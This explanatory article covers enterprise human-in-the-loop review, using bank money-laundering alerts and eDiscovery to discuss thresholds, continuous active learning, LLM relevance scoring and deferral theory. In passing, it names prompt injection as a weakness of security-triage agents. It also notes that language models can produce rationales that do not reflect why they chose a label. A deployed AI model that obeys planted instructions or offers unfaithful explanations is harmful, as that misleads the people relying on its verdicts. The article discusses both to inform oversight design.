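# AI that flags and experts who decide: human-in-the-loop decision making in enterprises

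## What it means for software to flag and an expert to decide

In human-in-the-loop decision making, a machine does part of the work of a decision and a person does the rest. In one version common in large firms, software reads every payment, message, document or claim and marks a small share for attention. A trained person examines the marked items and decides, or helps a superior decide, what the firm will do. The mark is called a flag, the software that places it is called a filter, and the flagged items waiting for a person form a review queue.

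Banks use this arrangement to look for money laundering. Legal teams use it to find, among millions of emails, the documents they must give the other side in a lawsuit. Security teams use it to monitor a company's network records, and an analyst works out whether an alert came from an attack or from an employee who forgot a password. Insurers send unusual claims to an adjuster, lenders send borderline applications to an underwriter, and drug companies sort reports of side effects so that a physician can judge whether the medicine was the likely cause. The bank version is the easiest to follow because US regulators have written down its steps.

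### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $3,000 in cash in a US bank account on ten different days within about two weeks. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government, and splitting cash into smaller sums to avoid that report is an offence called structuring. The bank's monitoring software flags the account because it has a rule for small cash deposits that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the FFIEC manual that US bank examiners use, gives this rule as an example.

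At this point nobody at the bank suspects the restaurateur. An inheritance or the sale of a house can trigger the same kind of rule, so the FFIEC does not count the flag as detection. A bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity, starting only once a review has found the activity suspicious. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four other regulators told banks in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a report.

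An analyst then opens the customer's file. She compares the deposits with the account's history and with what the bank knows about the business, and she may also search news reports. She may find that the restaurant does most of its trade in August, or that it closed last year. She writes up her findings and recommends whether the bank should report the activity.

Her recommendation goes to a final decision maker, who may be one officer or a committee. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) sets out the legal test, which covers transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious. Activity can be suspicious because it has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank, after examining the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation for it. Two competent officers could disagree about the restaurant, and FFIEC calls the choice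 "an inherently subjective judgment". If the decision maker chooses to report, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN.

The case involves three roles. The software is the filter. The analyst is the reviewer, who examines the flagged item. The officer is the decision owner, who has authority over the outcome and answers for it. In a small bank, one employee may be both reviewer and decision owner, while a large bank may give each step its own department.

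Authority distinguishes the decision owner. In *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*, Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021), compliance specialists at the American Bankers Association, consider a case in which a business unit that knows the customer thinks a suspicious activity report is unnecessary, but the bank's compliance officer wants to file one. They answer that the officer's decision prevails, and regulators have fined banks whose business lines overruled the officer. In Britain, HMRC's *Nominated Officer* describes a similar post, held by an employee who receives internal reports of suspicion, evaluates them and passes them to the National Crime Agency where necessary. JMLSG (2026), which writes guidance on money laundering for British financial firms, adds that a firm's reporting officer must be free to deal with the agency on their own authority.

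### The decisions that no person sees

If the bank's only cash rule in the restaurant case flagged deposits above $10,000 in a day, the ten deposits of $3,000 would never reach the analyst. The bank would then have decided not to report the restaurateur, with the same result as if the officer had closed the file, but without anyone reviewing the deposits. Most items that pass through a filter are dismissed this way, without human review.

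Managers choose, once for all items, the rules and the threshold, which is the score above which the software flags an item. The FFIEC expects them to be able to explain both.

At Bank of America, thousands of cases that should have been reported never reached an investigator because of one such number. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank, which admitted to FinCEN that it had violated the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, between 2018 and 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), the bank's software gave points to each alert, grouped the alerts by customer, and generally opened a case for investigators only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank had first set this threshold by "stakeholder judgment"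 and kept it until December 2023. Yet between 38% and 45% of the groups that scored just under 20 turned out to warrant a report. After the bank lowered the threshold, a search of past activity found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion.

Reviewers can also shape what later reviewers see. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, the lawyers Crowley and Priamursky (2026) describe another part of the same bank's system, which automatically released a payment if its alert matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false alarm. The analyst's judgement about one payment became a standing rule for similar payments, with no written explanation.

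Even when a person makes the decision, there may be little record of it. The examiners' manual advises banks to document their reasons for not filing a report, but FinCEN and the other regulators stated in October 2025 that banks are not required to do so. A firm that keeps no record of these decisions will find it hard to learn later whether its reviewers were right.

### Measuring a filter on 100 items

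In a simple example, 10 of 100 payments deserve a report, so the base rate is 10%. The software scores every payment from 0 to 100 and flags those above a threshold of 70. It flags 20 payments, including 8 of the 10 that deserve a report.

Recall is the share of relevant items that the filter finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The other 12 flagged payments are false alarms. The elusion rate is the share of unflagged items that are relevant, here 2 of the 80 payments that no one will read, or 2.5%.

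Now the bank lowers the threshold to 50.

| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments | 20 | 40 |
| Relevant payments found | 8 | 10 |
| False alarms | 12 | 30 |
| Relevant payments missed | 2 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Precision | 40% | 25% |

The analysts had to read 20 more files to find the last two relevant payments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed payment costs and what an analyst's hour costs, and the software cannot determine either. Bank of America faced the same trade-off on a larger scale. It expected the lower threshold to double its investigations and require about 750 more staff, as The Legal 500 reports.

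Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A filter that flagged nothing at all would be right about 90 of the 100 payments.

The base rate, meaning the share of payments that are relevant, affects precision more than newcomers tend to expect. If the same software, at the threshold of 70, screens 1,000 payments of which only 10 are relevant, it still finds 8. But it wrongly flagged 12 of the 90 harmless payments before, and at that rate it now wrongly flags 132 of the 990. Precision falls from 40% to under 6%, although the software hasn't changed. Precision this low is common in banking. *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks*, an article in The Paypers, cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. The industry calls this figure the "false-positive rate". Statisticians use the same term for the share of harmless items that a filter flags, which is 13% in the toy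 example, so a low rate in a vendor's brochure is hard to interpret unless the vendor states which definition it uses.

A bank can calculate precision from its review queue because analysts check every flagged item. Recall is harder to measure because the misses are among the unflagged items, which no one reviews. To estimate it, someone has to review a sample of those items.

### How much the person does

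In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* lists three models of oversight from the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in the process; in the strict form, nothing happens until that person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human in command, a person sets limits on how the system runs and decides whether and when to use it.

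In October 2026, FIS, which supplies software to banks, began selling an AI agent that gathers the evidence on an alert and recommends an outcome. An analyst must confirm the outcome before any case closes, The Paypers reports, which puts a human in the loop. An agent that the British bank Starling introduced the same month goes further. *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*, also in The Paypers, reports that it investigates an alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, so an outsider cannot tell which of the three models applies.

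The labels describe individual items better than whole firms. A human is in the loop when the software flags the restaurateur's deposits, but when it doesn't flag another customer's deposits, the only person involved is whoever set the threshold, perhaps years earlier. A bank can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop even if that is true for only a small fraction of its payments.

Experts can also approve a system's work without giving it much thought. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a post on a University of Kent blog, gives the example of a member of staff who sees an AI system's summary of a student's enquiry and three buttons to approve, edit or refer it. The system has already chosen the category and left out whatever it treated as irrelevant. If dozens of cases are waiting, approval is the quickest way through them. There is a similar doubt about the FIS agent. Amalgamated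 Bank, which helped to design it, projects that it will cut the time for a first review of an alert by more than 90%. Yet FIS cites an estimate that analysts spend only 40% to 60% of their investigation time assembling data. If both figures are roughly right, some of the time saved must come from what analysts now spend thinking about the case.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes between having a person present and benefiting from their involvement. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person is actively involved and improves the decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. People who accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, a habit known as automation bias, provide neither kind of oversight. When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations,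 the EDPS advises the firm to presume the process is automated and apply the corresponding safeguards.

### Why firms want the filter and keep the expert

Firms want software to filter cases because there are so many. *Getting to Effectiveness*, from the Bank Policy Institute, surveyed 19 US banks that employed more than 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts that remained after filtering and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Smaller banks can end up with even fewer reports per alert. Napier AI, a software vendor, cites a US government report in which one community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports.

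Each report also takes a long time to produce. A later survey by the institute put the average at 21.41 staff hours, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report*. The figures aren't directly comparable because FinCEN left out reviewing alerts and running the monitoring system. The institute also lobbies for banks, which want lighter rules. Even at FinCEN's figure, no bank could examine every payment that closely.

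An expert still decides, partly because the law in many fields requires a responsible person, and partly because the expert can find context that the data lacks. For example, a transaction record shows that a restaurateur made ten cash deposits, but an analyst can find out that the card machine broke, which the record may not show.

Liability is another reason to have a person decide, since no one can prosecute software. ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, written for British accountants, warns that an officer who has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering can commit an offence by failing to report it. In a 1979 training manual, IBM concluded more generally that a computer must never make a management decision because no one can hold it accountable. Bonderud's *AI decision-making* quotes that line alongside a consultant's remark that when accountability is spread across a whole organisation,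 often no one is accountable. Naming an officer solves that problem but does not necessarily improve the decisions, and EDPS warns against adding a person merely to deflect responsibility for what a system does.

So the existence of the workflow proves little about its worth. Judging that requires evidence on three questions. Does the filter find what matters, including items that no one would otherwise read? Does the expert's review change outcomes? Can the firm tell when the filter or the review fails? Bank of America's own tests had picked up the problem below its threshold. But in 2023, according to The Legal 500, the bank's head of financial crimes had a manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the second version concluded that the system was "working as intended".

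## How software turns a stream of text into a review queue

Bank of America's 20-point threshold was one setting in a longer process. Software collects items before scoring them, and later steps determine who reads a flagged item and what they see beside it. Researchers have published the algorithms used in legal document review, so a lawsuit makes a good example.

Suppose customers sue a company that makes electric heaters. The company must hand over every document about whether its staff knew that the heater's switch could overheat. Its two million emails include this invented one, from an engineer to a colleague:

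> The third one came back from Leeds today. Same brown mark by the dial as the other two. Call me, let's not put this in writing.

The email could decide the case, yet the words "heater", "switch", "overheat" and "fire" do not appear in it.

### Collecting the emails and cutting the pool

The company copies its mailboxes and shared drives into one database and extracts the text. If the engineer attached a photograph of the brown mark, the photograph may enter the database as an empty document. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, part of the manual for a leading legal review tool, lists empty, very short and very long documents among those that return an error no matter how often the user retries them. In the experiments for *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman had their software read only the first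 30,000 bytes of each document, or roughly 5,000 words, so nothing later in a long report could affect its score.

Lawyers then often use search terms to shrink the pool. A search for "overheat", "burn", "fire" or "switch" would miss the Leeds email, and no later step could recover it, however good the scoring model. Across eight review tasks, Cormack and Grossman found that one 46-term query retrieved 26% of the relevant documents. A 98-term query retrieved 99%, but only about 2% of its results were relevant.

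People searching for documents may not notice how many relevant ones they have missed. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe a test by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals refined their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. Around 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results gave them little reason to suspect they had missed so many.

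Software next removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find: the software computes a short fingerprint of each file and keeps one file per fingerprint. Near-duplicates need a rule for how similar two files must be to count as the same, and a loose rule could merge two drafts of a safety report that differ by one important sentence. The database should still record every mailbox that held a copy, since it may matter who received the email.

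### Scoring with rules or with a trained classifier

The simplest way to score the remaining emails is a keyword rule, such as ten points for "overheat" and two for "dial". The Leeds email gets two points. Anyone can read such a rule and explain it to a judge, but it catches the Leeds email only if whoever wrote the rule thought of brown marks in advance.

A classifier instead gets its rules from examples that experts have labelled. In a common design, training gives each word a weight, and an email's score is the sum of its words' weights, adjusted for how often each word occurs. If lawyers have already marked several emails about returns from Leeds and discoloured dials as relevant, the words "Leeds", "brown" and "dial" will carry positive weights. The engineer's email then ranks higher without anyone writing a rule for it.

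The question is which examples the lawyers should label. In continuous active learning (CAL), they always label the items that currently look most relevant. Cormack and Grossman, who developed the method, set out a version that needs only one relevant document to begin:

1. A lawyer supplies that document, which can be a real email or an artificial one made from the text of the court request.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and provisionally treats them as irrelevant. When relevant documents are rare, nearly all of these provisional labels are right.
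3. The software trains a classifier on this set, removes the 100 random documents and ranks the emails that nobody has read.
4. A lawyer reads the top-ranked email and marks it relevant or not.
5. The software adds the lawyer's label to the training set and returns to step 2 with fresh random documents. Each round serves about a tenth more emails than the last, starting with one, then two, then three.

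The review queue therefore changes order as the lawyers work. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which reviewers keep reading from the old ranking until the classifier has retrained and produced a new one. In some older systems, experts labelled the documents that the classifier was least certain about, then training stopped and the classifier's final ranking was used. Someone had to judge when the classifier was trained well enough to stop. CAL avoids that judgement because training and review are the same activity.

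Someone must still decide when to stop reading. Wang, Grossman and Hyun (2020), in *Participation in TREC 2020 COVID Track Using Continuous Active Learning*, used a rule that ends the review when *n* ≥ *a* × *m* + *b*, where *m* is the number of relevant documents that reviewers have read, *n* is the number of irrelevant ones, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 100, a team that has found 400 relevant emails stops after reading 500 irrelevant ones. The rule ends the review once reviewers are finding few relevant documents, but a relevant email worded unlike anything the lawyers have labelled may still be near the bottom of the queue. Teams under pressure can also easily abandon the rule. Wang and her colleagues ran out of time in their first round and stopped at 40 documents per topic.

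CAL also spreads reviewers' mistakes. If a lawyer wrongly marks the Leeds email irrelevant, the company withholds it, and the next round of training lowers the weights of "Leeds" and "dial" for every other email. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes this loop in a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, where the review team's standard quality check could not detect it.

### Labelling a sample instead of everything

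Under CAL, lawyers read every relevant email that the company finds, even if there are 40,000 of them. *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) introduced S-CAL, a sampled version that avoids this. Its labelling effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents in the training pool, so each tenfold increase in the pool adds roughly the same amount of reading.

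S-CAL also takes the highest-ranked emails in growing batches, but once the batches are large, lawyers label only a random sample of each. The patent *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach* gives the formula for estimating the number of relevant emails from these samples. If lawyers read *b* of the *B* emails in a batch and find *r* relevant, the software adds *r* × *B*/*b* to its running estimate. For example, if they read 20 of 200 emails and find 5 relevant, it adds 50.

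Suppose the company runs S-CAL on a random 50,000 of its emails and the running estimate ends at 1,000. The patent suggests multiplying by about 1.05 to correct for undercounting, which gives 1,050 relevant emails and a base rate of 2.1%. If the company wants 80% recall, it needs a threshold that captures about 840 of them. The software goes back to the round in which the running estimate first reached 840 and finds the emails that no batch had yet included. The highest score among those emails becomes the threshold, which the software can then apply to all two million emails. Both the estimate and the threshold depend on the lawyers' labels, so if the team overlooks coded language, the estimate will be precise but will leave out relevant emails that use it.

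### Scoring with written criteria

With a large language model, the lawyer describes what counts as relevant instead of labelling hundreds of examples. Relativity says its tool accepts up to 15,000 characters of instructions, including a summary of the case, the people involved and any jargon. The model receives these instructions with the text of each email and returns a label from 0 to 4, a written rationale, a counterargument and up to five quoted passages.

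For the Leeds email, a capable model might return a 3 for "relevant" and quote the sentence about the brown mark. Its training text will have included many descriptions of scorched appliances, so it can connect the mark with heat even if no lawyer has labelled a similar email. The counterargument might be that the mark could be dirt or "the third one" a kettle.

Vague criteria undermine this advantage. If the lawyer asks for "documents about product safety", the model may flag every fire-drill notice and give the Leeds email a 1, since it doesn't mention safety. A better instruction would be to flag any message in which an employee notices a possible sign of overheating, whatever words they use. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can produce drastically different labels, and proposes splitting relevance into separate criteria, grading each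 one and combining the grades. Here the model could give separate grades for whether the email concerns the heater, describes damage and reveals what staff knew.

Grossman, Cormack and the lawyer Jason Baron raised a similar objection in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (National Law Review, 2024). They compared writing prompts to writing keyword searches, because both depend heavily on the writer's skill. Models have improved a great deal since then, but wording still matters. Relativity's *Revising the prompt criteria* (2026) tells users to try their criteria on a sample, compare the model's labels with a human reviewer's, read the model's rationales and revise the criteria.

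Even with identical instructions, labels can change between runs. Relativity describes the typical shift as small, such as from 1 ("not relevant") to 2 ("borderline"). But if the company reviews everything labelled 2 or above, that shift determines whether a lawyer sees the email.

### Agents that search other records

A keyword rule, a classifier and a prompted model all score the email using only its text. A language-model agent can also run searches and use the results to choose its next step. Given the Leeds email, it might query the company's returns database, find three heaters sent back from Leeds with "discolouration near switch" and recommend escalating the matter to a senior lawyer. If the search found three returned kettles instead, the agent might recommend closing the matter.

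Security teams use the same approach. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that look up user accounts and activity logs before giving a verdict on an alert. For example, the agents can check whether someone logged in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. They took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 28 for a single prompt. At that rate, one such system would need almost ten years to work through two million emails, so it makes sense to run agents only on items that a faster filter has already flagged.

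An agent's verdict also depends on the records it can reach. If the Leeds depot never entered its returns in the database, the search comes back empty and the email looks harmless. Wei and colleagues list incomplete results among their system's weaknesses. They also list prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a record and the model follows it as an instruction.

### From scores to a threshold

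A score is calibrated if it matches how often items with that score are relevant, or P(relevant | score = *p*) = *p*. For example, about 20% of all emails scored 20% should be relevant. Uncalibrated scores can still rank emails correctly, which is enough for deciding what to read next, but the company can't use them to estimate how many relevant emails it will miss. If 1.9 million unflagged emails have an average calibrated score of 0.1%, the company should expect about 1,900 of them to be relevant.

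To check calibration, experts label a random sample of emails from each range of scores. Labels from an ordinary CAL review aren't suitable, because lawyers have mostly read the top-ranked emails. Labels from S-CAL are more suitable, since the software records what fraction of each batch the lawyers read and can weight their labels accordingly. Scores can also become miscalibrated later. If the company adds the marketing department's mailboxes, where relevant emails are rarer, the same score may overstate the chance that an email is relevant.

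A tool that returns only a few labels causes a different problem. Suppose the model labels 10,000 emails as follows:

| Label | Emails with this label | Emails to read if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|
| 4, highly relevant | 150 | 150 |
| 3, relevant | 450 | 600 |
| 2, borderline | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 1 or 0, not relevant | 7,000 | 10,000 |

If the lawyers have time to review 1,500 emails, they must either leave much of that time unused or find time to review 3,000. With a classifier that gives nearly every email a different score, they could set the threshold almost anywhere in between.

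Cormack and Grossman (2026) make this criticism of Relativity's tool in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. In the Redgrave study they found only two workable thresholds, a strict one that took the top two labels and a liberal one that added borderline documents and those that had returned errors, and they saw no principled way to choose between the two. They developed the rival methods, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the limitation follows from the small number of labels. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 100 would help only if emails with higher scores were relevant more often, which the company would have to check against expert labels.

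### What the evidence beside a flag is worth

Once an email passes the threshold, the software attaches material to help the reviewer. With a classifier, this can be as simple as highlighting. Wang and colleagues highlighted the five highest-weighted words in each document. Those words actually raised the score, because the score is a sum of word weights.

A language model can attach quoted passages, so a lawyer can check within seconds that the words exist and read the sentences around them. Relativity automatically compares each quotation with the source text and marks the result as an error if it can't find a match. This catches invented quotations, but odd formatting in a spreadsheet can also trigger an error.

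The check does not catch invented reasons. A rationale might correctly quote "same brown mark by the dial" and then add that the engineer had opened the heater and found a burnt switch, which the email does not mention. Cameron reports Grossman's point that a citation shows that the software consulted the right document, but not that it interpreted it correctly. The quotations may also be one-sided. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) therefore requires its system for bank alerts to list contradicting and missing evidence as well as the evidence that supports its recommendation.

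Shorter extracts save time but can remove context. In simulations, *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) found that labelling single sentences trained a classifier about as accurately as labelling whole documents and took less effort. But a lawyer making the final decision on the Leeds email would need the whole message, and probably the colleague's reply.

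A well-written rationale may also have little to do with why the model chose its label. The model generates the rationale as text, and nothing guarantees that this text accurately describes how the model arrived at the label. The 3 might have depended on the engineer's name in the case summary, while the rationale discusses the brown mark. One test is to delete the sentence about the mark from the input and run the model again. If the email still gets a 3, that sentence wasn't necessary for the label.

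Torres and colleagues apply this kind of test to bank alerts. They remove a fact, such as a link to a high-risk customer, and check whether the recommendation and its citations change accordingly. On synthetic data, their system scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations but only 0.76 on this test. An explanation can therefore have valid citations and still not reflect the reasons for the decision.

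Reviewers may still find such explanations persuasive. In the Redgrave study, an expert reread 151 close calls alongside the AI's reasoning and changed or softened his view on 16. Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

### Guessing when the answer isn't there

Sometimes the correct output is "cannot tell". The Leeds email doesn't specify what "the third one" is, so "heater" would be a guess, even if it turned out to be right.

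The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. In September 2026 the firm reported rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

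In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

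The test covers facts recalled from memory, whereas a review tool is given the email to read, so these figures do not mean that 59% of a model's flags would be wrong. But they suggest that two leading models given the same unclear email could differ greatly in how often they report uncertainty. A company should test this on its own documents, including some that don't contain the answer.

### Routing and logging

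Labeling an item as uncertain helps only if a person then reviews it. In the security system built by Wei and colleagues, an alert with too little evidence is labeled "undetermined", a type of non-actionable alert. Unless the firm has someone check these alerts, they are handled as if nothing were wrong. Relativity separates failed documents by giving them a score of -1, and recommends that people read those with citation errors if a retry doesn't help.

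Routing also determines whether the expert decides at all. Relativity's tool stores its predictions separately from the lawyers' decisions, which makes the two easy to compare. But a user who trusts the predictions can copy them in bulk into the fields for lawyers' decisions. Those fields then contain thousands of entries for emails that perhaps no lawyer has read.

A useful log records who or what made each decision, along with the score, the threshold, the evidence on the reviewer's screen and the versions of the model and criteria. It should also cover unflagged emails, so that the company can later work out why it missed one. Version numbers matter because the meaning of a score can change. Until April 2026, Relativity used a score of 0 for junk such as blank files. Since then, a 0 can also mean a readable document that the model rated highly irrelevant.

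## What theory predicts when a filter is followed by an expert

Suppose a bank's filter screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are relevant. The filter has 90% recall, so it flags 900 of the relevant messages. It also flags 2% of the other 999,000, which adds 19,980 false alarms. The bank's experts receive 20,880 messages, of which 4.3% are relevant, and nobody reads the remaining 979,120.

If the experts recognise 90% of the relevant messages they read, they find 810 and wrongly dismiss 90. The other 100 relevant messages never reach a person. The table compares these experts with a weaker team that recognises 70%.

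| | Experts recognise 90% | Experts recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages found | 810 | 630 |
| Missed because the filter did not flag them | 100 | 100 |
| Missed because an expert dismissed them | 90 | 270 |
| Overall recall | 81% | 63% |

### Why the two recall rates multiply

The bank finds a relevant message only if the filter flags it and an expert then recognises it. The share of relevant messages that pass both steps is

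overall recall = filter's recall × experts' recall on flagged items

In the example, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds even if the filter and the experts find the same messages difficult, provided the experts' figure is measured on flagged items. A bank that tests its experts on textbook cases may get a higher figure than they achieve on the real queue.

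Perfect experts would raise overall recall only to 90%, because they cannot recover what the filter did not flag. The formula also helps a manager decide which step to improve. With the weaker team, raising the filter's recall from 90% to 95% lifts overall recall to 66.5%, while raising the experts' recall from 70% to 75% lifts it to 67.5%. A point gained at the weaker step raises overall recall more, though it may also cost more.

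False alarm rates also multiply, so the experts' review reduces the number of false alarms. If the experts wrongly accept 5% of the harmless messages in their queue, 999 of the 19,980 false alarms remain. With the stronger team, 45% of the messages the experts accept are relevant, compared with 4.3% of those they receive.

The bank could lower the threshold to catch more of the 100 relevant messages the filter missed. Suppose the filter then flags 980 relevant messages and 10% of the harmless ones. The queue grows to 100,880 messages, fewer than 1% of them relevant. If the experts still recognised 90% of the relevant ones, they would find 882. But people tend to miss rare targets, and if the experts recognised fewer than about 83%, they would find fewer than the original 810 while reading almost five times as many messages.

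### When a message is worth reading

Let *p* be the probability that a message is relevant, *d* the share of relevant messages that experts recognise, *L* the loss from a miss and *c* the cost of a review. If nobody reads the message, the expected loss is *pL*. If an expert reads it, the bank pays *c* and still loses *L* when the message is relevant and the expert fails to recognise it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Reading is the cheaper choice when

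*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a review costs $30 and has a 90% chance of catching a problem that would lose $30,000, *p* must exceed 30 / (0.9 × 30,000), which is about 0.11%, or one message in 900.

A message picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being relevant, just under that threshold, so reading all million messages would cost slightly more than it saved. The filter makes review worthwhile by concentrating relevant messages in the queue. Reviewing all 20,880 queued messages costs $626,400 and prevents losses of $24.3 million.

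These averages do not show whether the bank has set the threshold well. Only about 0.01% of the unflagged messages are relevant, but a few unflagged messages may have a 0.5% chance of being relevant and be worth reading. Some flagged messages may have a chance below 0.11% and not be worth reading. To check the threshold, the bank has to look at messages close to it, which requires calibrated scores.

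The rule also implies that a bank with weaker experts should send them fewer messages, because each review prevents less loss. At 70% detection, the threshold rises to 0.14%. Wrongly accepted messages also raise the threshold. If experts accept 5% of harmless messages and each mistake costs $200 to correct, a review effectively costs another $10, and the threshold for the stronger team becomes about 0.15%.

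### When there are too few experts

The cost rule assumes that the bank can always buy another review for $30. If its experts have time for only 5,000 of the 20,880 flagged messages, the order of the queue affects how many relevant messages they find. A random 5,000 would contain about 216 relevant messages, of which the stronger team would find 194. If the software's scores put 700 relevant messages in the top 5,000, the team would find 630.

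The experts should start with the messages where *p* × *d* × *L* is largest, allowing for any that take longer to read. If the last message they have time for has a 0.5% chance of being relevant, reading it prevents an expected loss of $135. The bank would gain by hiring more experts as long as another review costs less than the loss it prevents. Until it hires them, its real threshold is 0.5%.

A backlog raises the threshold further, because each new case sent to an expert delays others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove a version of the cost rule that includes this delay. Their system sends a case to an expert when the expected cost of the software's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected future cost of a longer queue.

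In a simple case, one expert finishes one message an hour, no more messages arrive, and each hour of waiting costs $1 per message. Adding a message to a queue of 269 then costs $270 in waiting time on top of the $30 review, which raises the threshold tenfold, to 1.1%. If more messages were on the way, they would wait longer too, and the threshold would be even higher. The proof assumes that experts are always right, whereas these figures keep the 90% detection rate.

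Human reviewers can be extremely scarce. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Many platforms use fixed thresholds, removing posts that score very high, keeping those that score very low and sending the rest to people. When posts surge, the middle group is more than reviewers can handle. At quiet times reviewers could correct some of the automatic decisions, but fixed thresholds don't send them those posts. Lykouris and Weng instead raise the threshold for review as similar posts accumulate in the queue.

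Both groups of researchers also address the problem that the software learns whether it was right only on cases that an expert reviews. If its first few "medium confidence" answers happen to be correct, it may accept all later ones without review and never get evidence that the early run was luck. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, so poorly understood cases go to experts until enough results come in. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions. A firm can also have people check a sample of unflagged items.

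### Training a system to choose who decides

The analysis so far assumes that experts have the same detection rate for every message. Real analysts are better at some cases than others, and a method called learning to defer uses this by training a system to choose which cases go to a person, based on records of where people and software were right. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the example of content moderation, where people may understand satire that software treats as literal.

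Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to the expert. The training data include the correct answer and the expert's answer for each case. If all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that case.

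Suppose the classifier is 80% sure about two bank alerts, one on a restaurant's cash deposits and one on a cryptocurrency transfer. If analysts judge 95% of restaurant alerts and 70% of cryptocurrency alerts correctly, the system should send the restaurant alert to an analyst and decide the cryptocurrency alert itself. A single confidence threshold would treat the two alerts alike because the classifier is equally sure about both.

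Training the classifier and the rejector together can also change what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

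Deferral still gives each case to either the software or the person, and some cases need both. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example in which the software has a patient's vital signs and the expert knows the patient's history from talking to them. If the right treatment depends on both, a system that chooses between the software's prediction and the expert's can do worse than one that feeds the history into the software's model.

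A firm may also prefer to limit errors instead of minimising cost. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a method that uses experts' evaluations of the AI's output to automate as much work as possible while controlling the error rate among answers released without review. When relevant items are rare, a low error rate can still leave a significant share of them undetected. In the million-message example, only 0.01% of the unflagged messages are relevant, but these make up a tenth of all relevant messages.

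### Whether to automate, delegate or show advice

Once a case goes to a person, the firm must decide whether to show them the software's assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reduces this choice to one curve that a firm can measure.

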